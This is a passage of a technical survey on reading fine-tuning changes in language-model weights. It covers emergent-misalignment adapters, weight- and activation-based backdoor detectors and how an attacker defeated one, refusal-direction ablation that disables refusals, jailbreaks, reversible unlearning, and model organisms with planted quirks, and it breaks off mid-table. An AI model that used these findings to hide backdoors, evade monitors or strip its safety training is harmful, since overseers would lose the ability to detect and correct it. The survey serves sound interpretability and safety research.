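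The individual rows and columns mean little by themselves, because $BA=(BM)(M^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $M$. The usual way to settle on one set of pieces is the singular value decomposition (SVD),

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which the detected directions $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the written directions $u_i$, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each piece. For LoRA this is cheap. Rane obtained the singular values from an $r\times r$ matrix without ever computing $\Delta W$.

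The components of an SVD don't always match individual concepts. For example, if cars raised sarcasm by 2 and health raised it by 1, the whole update would be a single component that detects the direction $(0.89, 0.45)$, a mixture of the two subjects.

### Comparing the pieces with features

Usually, only one side of each piece can be compared with features of the residual stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) divides a layer's matrices into readers, which take the residual stream as input, and writers, which add to it. The direction in the residual stream is $v_i$ for a reader and $u_i$ for a writer, and the other vector belongs to the layer's internal units.

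For a writer, a researcher can measure the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and each feature's decoder direction. The best match should be compared with what chance would produce. With 100,000 random features in 4,096 dimensions, the closest one would have an absolute similarity of about 0.07, so a match at that level is no better than chance. For a reader, it is more informative to find the texts on which $v_i\cdot h$ is largest and look for what they share, as one would to label a feature.

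An SAE trained on the original model may have no features that closely match what a LoRA adapter adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that when such SAEs reconstruct the adapter's contribution, the error is larger than the signal. The adapters' directions were about 74° from the SAE's feature directions at every rank, and higher ranks only activated more of these weakly aligned features. As with steering vectors, the SAE's offsets may cause some of this error.

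### Adapters with a single direction

At rank one, the single number $a\cdot h$ shows how strongly the adapter acts on each token. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that one such adapter is enough to make Qwen2.5 14B broadly misaligned. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues studied a version with nine rank-1 adapters and concluded that six contribute to misalignment in general, while two contribute mainly to misalignment on the subject of the training data. They also extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tune and used it to reduce misalignment in others trained on different data.

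The single direction accounts for only part of a larger adapter's effect. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested how the released adapters affect a preference for harmless tasks that appears when the model predicts what a user will write. The rank-1 adapters for sports and finance advice removed about half of this preference, and the rank-32 ones removed far more.

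Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp turn in the adapter's direction during training, which looked like the moment when misalignment arises. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, rebuilt the single-adapter setup and trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They found a sudden turn at step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and across training such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour. They also found that the model could become misaligned again after the safe phase when the safe and risky answers were matched in length. In their first runs, the safe answers were much longer, and 40 safe examples had seemed to remove the misalignment permanently.

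A minimal adapter may also work differently from a full fine-tune on the same data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Their measure of movement towards a misalignment direction fell from +0.17 at rank 1 to −0.10 with full fine-tuning. With a second, independently built direction, all the values for this model were negative, though full fine-tuning still had the lowest. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, and steering the model away from the misalignment direction during that training raised the rate from about 19% to 28%. A direction that explains a rank-1 adapter may therefore not explain other fine-tunes, and it has to be tested on each.

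Reasoning is a more ambitious test of what a rank-1 update can do. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They put rank-1 adapters on seven matrices in each of 64 layers. Each adapter produces one number per token, for a total of 448.

| Benchmark | Original | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tune | Share of gain recovered |
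|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is rough because the exam has only 30 problems, so the LoRA and the full fine-tune differ by three.

Some of the 448 numbers have a clear meaning. One is high on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables in mathematics, and another on the numbers that mark positions in a molecule. A language model judged 22% of them to have one clean meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons. Compared with neurons, more of them respond to answers, instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. An SAE trained on all 448 gave about 2,000 features, of which 62% had one clean meaning, so the combinations are easier to interpret than the single adapters, even at rank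 one.

The causal evidence is weaker. Removing all the MLP adapters did much more damage than removing all the attention adapters, and left the model below its original score on one benchmark. But the two groups were trained together, so the adapters that remain may do harm simply because the others are missing. Steering with single directions was inconclusive. It had a visible effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then mostly wrote "Wait". Hu, Ward and colleagues later built transcoder adapters that gave firmer causal results about that word.

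### The largest new direction may not carry the skill

It is natural to start with the largest piece of an update, but size is not the same as importance for the trained task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, applied the SVD to the whole weight matrix before and after training. They call a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original singular vectors $x_i$:

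$$\max_i\,\cos(y_j,x_i)<\epsilon.$$

LoRA fine-tunes of LLaMA2 7B had intruder dimensions among their top ten singular vectors at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tunes almost never had them, and neither did a rank-2,048 LoRA trained on mathematics.

An intruder does not necessarily mean that the model has acquired a new concept. The original singular vectors can span the whole space, so an intruder may be an even mixture of hundreds of them.

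Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the largest intruder in each matrix and measured both the trained skill and forgetting, the loss of the model's original ability to predict text. For one LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size reduced accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by 33%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size increased forgetting, so the effect is specific to intruders. In these models, much of what stood out in the weights was a side effect of training and contributed little to the skill. A list of features built from the largest directions could therefore describe the side effect accurately but miss the mechanism behind the skill.

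### Monitoring the changed directions

Even an unlabelled direction can be useful for monitoring. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 written directions $u_i$ of the weight change in each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, which gives 40 directions per layer. While the model runs, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a new input produces a similarity outside the range recorded so far, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

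The false alarm rate falls as traffic accumulates. After $n-1$ harmless inputs, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, though fewer would be enough if the values along different directions move together.

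Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. With false alarms below 1%, the monitor flagged more than 99% of triggered answers for seven of them and 93% for another. For the ninth, it flagged 67% of triggered answers and only 27% of the prompts before the model began to answer. They attribute this weaker result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic, and they got much better results with other words.

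For auditing, they collected the texts at both ends of each direction's range and had GPT-5.1 describe what these texts shared. Emoji appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B, two for Llama and one for OLMo. In replies where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them 50% of the time, OLMo 26% and Llama 6%, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how often a model shows the behaviour. It is also a poor guide to the training data, since no direction was described as political even though political content made up roughly 2–4% of the OLMo examples they sampled.

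This method also works only if the behaviour occurs in the traffic. The weights supply the directions, but if nobody types the trigger, there is no unusual text to read.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for traffic by translating each written direction into tokens. Multiplying $u_i$ directly by the output matrix, as with steering vectors, ignores what the later layers do to it, so they first multiply it by a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer:

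$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,u_i).$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" the model's final rescaling. Since $u_i$ and $-u_i$ fit the SVD equally well, they read both.

One test model, based on Qwen3.5 4B, brings up whales when the prompt contains a trigger string. A second version had a training penalty on whale words whenever the trigger was absent. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 words, combined over layers. The third row uses a refined estimate of $J_\ell$.

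| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on ordinary text | 131 | 13,983 |
| Next-token scores on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |
| Weights, through $J_\ell$ | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, read directly | 28 | 17 |

The refined weight method placed a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but it is easy to defeat. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP makes $\Delta W$ large in every direction without changing the model's behaviour, and training only the readers leaves the writers unchanged, so the method has nothing to analyse. Comparisons of activations and outputs still work in those cases, so an auditor should use them alongside the weight method. The test also scored words that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognise the important word in the list.

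Controls changed the interpretation of two results. In a model with a backdoor that switches off refusals, the method found words such as "illegal" and "harmful". With LoRA, these words ranked just as high in a control trained to refuse the same prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the readers for the trigger. It often ranked first or second, but it did so too in a control that had only learned to read the trigger.

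Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, makes such controls part of the score. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless on their own, because they correlated at 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Khilar therefore standardises them against several clean fine-tunes, as one would for a feature signature. The top-scoring token was then part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty reduced the success rate to zero without weakening the backdoor.

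In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), Bulut asked a language model to review a one-page summary of the tokens that a weight change affects most, along with a note on what the fine-tune was meant to do. The backdoor made generated code contact the wrong web host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, described the change correctly in all 40, and flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When the summary instead came from running the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, twelve forward passes in total, the reviewer flagged 46 of the full fine-tunes and 41 of the adapters. Running the models therefore worked at least as well as reading the weights, even though none of the tasks contained the trigger.

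### Training a model to describe its own update

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train one extra LoRA adapter instead of using directions. When added to a fine-tuned model, the adapter makes the model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They train it on thousands of fine-tunes with known answers.

In the main test, each fine-tune trained a model to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only after a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3 4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, while the fine-tuned model's own answers scored 1.21. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character. It also worked on fine-tunes of higher rank, and less reliably on full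 fine-tunes.

An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at naming the news story a model had learned, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on that task. A version trained to report the secret code got none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can set off its own hidden behaviour and notice the topic, whereas to find the code it would have to work backwards from the mechanism that detects it. Khilar's success with triggers doesn't contradict this, because that method tries every token in turn.

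Even a correct answer here describes only what the model learned to talk about, without identifying a feature or layer to test. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether the adapter works from the weights or from the activations those weights produce.

### Editing one fact

In all these cases training chose the update. With an edit of a single fact, a researcher calculates it. The best-known method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which treats a writer matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and $v_*$ is an output that makes the model answer "Rome". The edit is a single rank-one piece:

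$$\Delta W=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

It detects $C^{-1}k_*$ and writes the difference between the new value and the old one. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $(W+\Delta W)k_*=v_*$, as intended.

The matrix $C$ records how strongly keys usually point in each direction, and using its inverse in the detector limits the edit's effect on other keys. Suppose $k_*=(3,1)$ and the first coordinate is usually large, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An unrelated key $(3,0)$ would receive 90% of the edit if the detector were $k_*$ itself, but it receives 8% when the detector is $C^{-1}k_*=(0.03,1)$.

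Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model lost the fact, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Among the MLP activations, those in the middle layers at the subject's last token had the strongest effects, and edits there worked well. This looked like good evidence that the fact was stored there.

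In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layer where tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They found essentially no such relationship. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. In one variant of the editing task, tracing was somewhat informative, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

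An edit can work at a different place from the original mechanism. It only has to put a strong enough signal into the residual stream at a point where later layers will use it. That signal can outweigh the original mechanism's output while leaving the mechanism in place. Similarly, captopril lowers blood pressure by blocking ACE, but this doesn't prove that excess ACE had raised it. A successful edit shows that editing works at that location, but it doesn't show where the original mechanism is.

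Some edits meant to make a model forget a whole subject seem to leave the original knowledge in place. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a model trained with a method called RMU to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. By removing the changed directions from its activations, they recovered 77% of its original performance on the biology questions and 39% on the security ones, so RMU had evidently blocked much of the knowledge without erasing it. The same treatment did not work on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, perhaps because that training had changed the knowledge more deeply.

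Reading a change from the weights has the same limitation. The method correctly identified trigger words from weights in the early layers, but when Khilar reset every weight it had read to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

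## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. This training could remove an ability, build a new mechanism that blocks it, or redirect a mechanism the model already has. The difference matters because an ability that remains can return after a little more training, or through a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). Most of the evidence so far points to redirection, with some signs of small new mechanisms and very few of removal.

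### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers, learns to stop writing toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It minimises

$$-\log s\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

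where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $s$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

To find where toxicity comes from, Lee and colleagues wrote each MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot h).$$

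Neuron $i$ detects the direction $k_i$ and writes the direction $v_i$, and $g$ is close to zero when the neuron is inactive. A classifier trained to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations provides a direction to compare with each $v_i$. Several of the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ best matched this direction promote swear words and insults.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout. The toxic neurons still wrote the same directions but were less active, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted their inputs away from the directions that activate them.

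The shift came largely from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative $m_i$, so moving its $v_i$ in one direction pushes the activation in the opposite direction. If $m_i$ is −0.1 and $v_i$ moves by −0.01 along some direction, the neuron adds only 0.001 to the activation in that direction, but ten thousand such neurons add 10.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the $k_i$ of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the change. The ability to produce toxic text had therefore survived DPO. But making these neurons so much more sensitive would probably raise toxicity in the original model too, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them.

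A follow-up that included Lee found that it mostly was not. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons of each original model to their average activity after DPO and left everything else alone:

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
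| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All toxicity-reducing neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The last row covers every neuron whose output moved away from the toxic direction, which is 52–58% of all neurons. Changing these together beat DPO in two models and came close in the others. This is less surprising given that the selection leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity, but it still shows that the effect is spread across many neurons. An enrichment test on a set labelled "toxic" could detect a real drop in activity and still miss most of the mechanism.

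Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and spread out because DPO discourages the model from drifting far from the original. If so, training without that restraint might produce larger, more local changes.

### A separate response to unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found something closer to a new mechanism. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combines an operation with an object. In English terms, "design a bomb" would be unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" would be safe, so a request's safety depends on the combination. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe requests with a single null token and safe ones normally.

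They then examined the weight change $\Delta W$ in the MLPs of the last two layers. It had a strong effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. Its outputs also lay mostly outside the range of the original matrix. This second result means little by itself, because the first matrix of a standard MLP has four times as many outputs as inputs, so even a random direction would have at least 87% of its length outside the matrix's range. The better evidence is that the changes from ordinary instruction training, their baseline, lay outside the range to a much smaller degree.

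Jain and colleagues tested whether $\Delta W$ causes the refusals by replacing the trained weights with $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks, while its performance on safe requests held up. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. The most effective type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against one DPO-trained model.

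It is less clear how much of this applies to real models. Training every unsafe request towards one null token would by itself push their activations together. A single direction came to account for 62% of the variance among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B also separated safe from unsafe instructions, most clearly in the deeper layers. This is another reason to doubt Chopra's claim that safety training acts early. But the Llama experiments compared pretrained models with their chat versions, so $\Delta W$ there includes all the changes from chat training.

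According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work found that removing just 3% of a model's parameters, if they are carefully chosen, can undo its safety training. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two studies in which freezing such parameters to protect that training failed to keep a model safe during further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can evidently undo safety by changing other parameters, much as it still produced emergent misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the features behind it.

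### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported a much simpler mechanism. They made a steering vector from the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions and scaled it to length 1. Removing this direction $r$ from the activations,

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot r)\,r,$$

stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it is one of the most widely replicated results about safety training. The refusal vectors whose circuits Cheng and colleagues traced are directions of this kind.

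The refusal direction seems to exist before safety training. Arditi and colleagues also found it in four base models, which had no chat or safety training, and concluded that safety training repurposes it. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a vector from the chat model could switch refusal on and off in the base model.

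Recent base models have probably read many chatbot transcripts, so their pretraining may already have included some accidental safety training. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, did not fit the pattern of fine-tuning reinforcing an existing mechanism. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a co-author reports that Pythia 12B, trained on an older collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often clumsily. So a model can pick up some tendency to refuse without reading chatbot transcripts, but it is unclear how much of the mechanism in newer models comes from them.

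### Several kinds of refusal

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, and of questions that were too vague or that treated the model as a person. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

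Even that moderate similarity may be partly an artefact, because ten of the 11 directions are calculated by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. This shared subtraction alone would give a similarity of about 0.5 between categories that had nothing else in common, as happens in a library of fine-tunes that reuses one control.

Steering with any of the directions made the models refuse more, and they refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. At the strength Joad and colleagues reported, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds whichever direction they used. Rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ, although weaker steering also gave similar trade-offs. The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it say that it didn't understand, and others produced warnings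 about harm.

Removing directions separated them more clearly. The table shows the share of refused harmful prompts that the models stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture is also a single direction, so this result supports Arditi and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests. Averaging over many categories probably cancels what is specific to each topic and leaves what the refusals share. The first row is puzzling because Joad and colleagues say elsewhere that removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals.

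They also used SAEs to find the features that fire more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small core of these features recurred across the 11 categories, while many others were tied to one topic or style. Steering with the ten strongest features for a category had much the same effect as steering with the category's direction, while steering with random features had far less. These results describe refusal in finished chat models, so the analysis would have to include the base models to show which of these features safety training changed.

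*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two other revisions of the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found cone-shaped families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025, not the team that denoised steering vectors) separated recognising harm from refusing. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

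This result and Jain and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks produce activations similar to those of safe requests may both be right, although they seem to conflict. Jain and colleagues measured activations at the positions where the model produces its answer, which could well reflect whether the model is about to refuse more than whether it has recognised the request as harmful. Together, the results suggest that safety training mainly strengthens the connection between recognising harm and refusing, and that a jailbreak can break this connection without affecting the recognition.

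### Sorting the features of a preference-trained model

Researchers can use a crosscoder to search for changed features without assuming that the changes involve refusal or toxicity. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) applied one to the chat model Gemma 2 9B and a version trained further with SimPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, doesn't compare the model being trained to the original. The crosscoder had 114,688 features and read activations from layer 20. It used BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues found less likely to produce features that falsely appear exclusive to one model.

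The study found no features exclusive to either model, which I think is its most informative result. SimPO has no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the absence of new features is weak evidence against the idea that such a penalty keeps preference training's changes small. However, crosscoders can miss small changes, as the work on narrow fine-tunes showed.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with the base model instead, using two more crosscoders. These gave 113 features exclusive to the chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus labelled the features and sorted them into 30 categories within seven classes. The study reports only percentages, but they fit the following counts out of 112 and 89 features:

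| Class | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised skills, such as code | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| Languages and style | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Error handling | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The reported 32.8% increase in safety features is therefore a change from 18 features to 19, out of a smaller total. The largest reported change, a 151.7% rise in instruction following, is from two features to four, and the 68.5% fall in hallucination detection is from four to one. None of the seven differences in the table is larger than one standard error, even if we treat the features as independent.

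Boughorbel and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the share of each class in the whole dictionary. The two sets of features also come from separately trained crosscoders, which would probably differ somewhat even if the models were identical. Training two crosscoders on the same pair of models would show how much the class shares vary by chance. The categories were derived from the SimPO features, not fixed in advance.

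The study links the lost coding and mathematics features to scores on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With a correction for style, the SimPO version did score 12 points lower on mathematics, but it scored six points higher on coding, or 19 without the correction. In a second comparison, a DPO-trained version of the same chat model had a slightly smaller share of safety features than the original. That could be a real difference between the two methods or just noise.

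Even a reliable count of features would not measure their importance. In their study of reasoning training, Hu and colleagues also sorted their adapter's features into classes, but then removed each class and measured the effect. Removing about 16,000 reasoning features shortened answers by 4,422 tokens on average, from 7,216, while removing 85,000 general language features shortened them by 2,240. Removing the 19 safety features in the same way would show whether they contribute to safety.

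### Why training might not carry over

Some of these findings hold more widely than others. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in all 13 models they tested, and DPO changed the weights very little in all four models that Yang and colleagues trained. The evidence that refusal exists before safety training covers only a few base models, and LLaMA 1 is an exception. Toxicity has been restored through seven neurons only in GPT-2 medium, and the response specific to unsafe requests is clearest in an artificial language. The evidence for actual removal is weaker still. Perhaps the best candidate is the model trained to forget Harry Potter, which did not recover that knowledge when Zhong and Raghunathan removed the changed directions.

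Nobody appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of a current frontier model before and after safety or character training. Developers do have behavioural evidence. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

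Behavioural tests can show in which contexts training fails, but not why. Work on refusal suggests two explanations. Training may have taught the model to respond to something too specific, so the relevant features stay inactive in a new context, much as $\Delta W$ hardly responded to successful jailbreaks. Or the features may activate as they should but fail to affect the answer, as when a model represents a request as harmful and complies anyway. More varied training examples might fix the first problem. They might not help with the second, which would call for training that strengthens the link between recognition and behaviour.

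To find out why a trained character appears in some contexts but not others, a developer could identify the features that character training strengthened and measure them in both. If the features are inactive where the character is missing, adding their usual increase there should restore the behaviour. If they are already active there, the developer could examine what later layers do with them. Many of the features specific to Gemma's chat version are active mostly on chat template tokens, so a character that depends on such features could weaken when the model works as an agent on long stretches of code and tool output.

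## Checks on models with planted behaviours

Nobody knows in advance which features safety training will change, and the same is true of most other fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of the changes is correct. Methods therefore need testing on cases with a known answer. For language models, these cases are model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular behaviour. An investigator, often a language model agent, then tries to find the behaviour without being told what it is. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for species that are harder to study.

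Researchers know which behaviour they planted in a model and which data they used to plant it, but they seldom know which features produce the behaviour. Most tests on model organisms therefore measure whether a method can detect a behaviour, which is easier than attributing it to a mechanism.

### The first five tokens

Detection can be surprisingly easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares each fine-tuned model with its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between their middle-layer activations:

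$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x\big[h^1_j(x)-h^0_j(x)\big],\qquad j=1,\dots,5.$$

The researchers interpreted these average vectors in two main ways. They inserted each vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, so that the next token shows what the vector contains. They also used each vector to steer the fine-tuned model. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its vector decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it made the model include cats in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

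The study covers 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, then described what the fine-tune was for. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, giving 2 if it identified the broad aim and 4 or 5 if it included specific details.

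| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Broad aim found | Specific details found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With activation differences, the agent found the broad aim more than twice as often and, by the study's count, the details over 30 times as often. The second ratio is very imprecise because the agent found the details only one per cent of the time without activation differences. One per cent of 33 organisms is less than one organism, so the figure presumably counts individual runs. At five runs per organism, that would be one or two successes in 165 attempts.

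The study attributes the trace to overfitting. All the training documents for a false fact about baking concern baking, so the model can lower its loss by pushing every activation a little towards baking, whatever the text. To test this, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the original model's value along that one direction:

$$h^1\leftarrow h^1-\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,(h^1-h^0).$$

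This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the push only helps with the training documents. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace, because a constant push towards baking makes predictions of other text worse and the model has to learn when baking is relevant. In models trained on 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding 4,000 samples of web text weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 samples, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the drop may come from the behaviour itself being weaker.

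The high scores therefore depend on unusually uniform training data. Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no trace, and fine-tuning on a broader domain left a trace of intermediate strength. A method that does well on these model organisms could easily fail on a developer's safety training, though it may suit a customer's fine-tune on one narrow dataset. Even a method with a perfect score would identify only what the training documents were about, not how the model comes to recommend baking cakes at 450°F.

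### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted eight false facts about baking as well as their quirks about submarines and Italian food. Six of their seven methods train a finished model further on example conversations, documents that embed the quirk, or preference pairs (using DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, works the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers used in the original training, altering less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs.

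This produced 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Another 96 came from distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a teacher that has the quirk. Each student's base model differed from its teacher's.

A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on 435 test prompts. The rates were roughly 30% of answers for baking, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. They then tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often the oracle's descriptions led to the right quirk:

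| Models | Average success |
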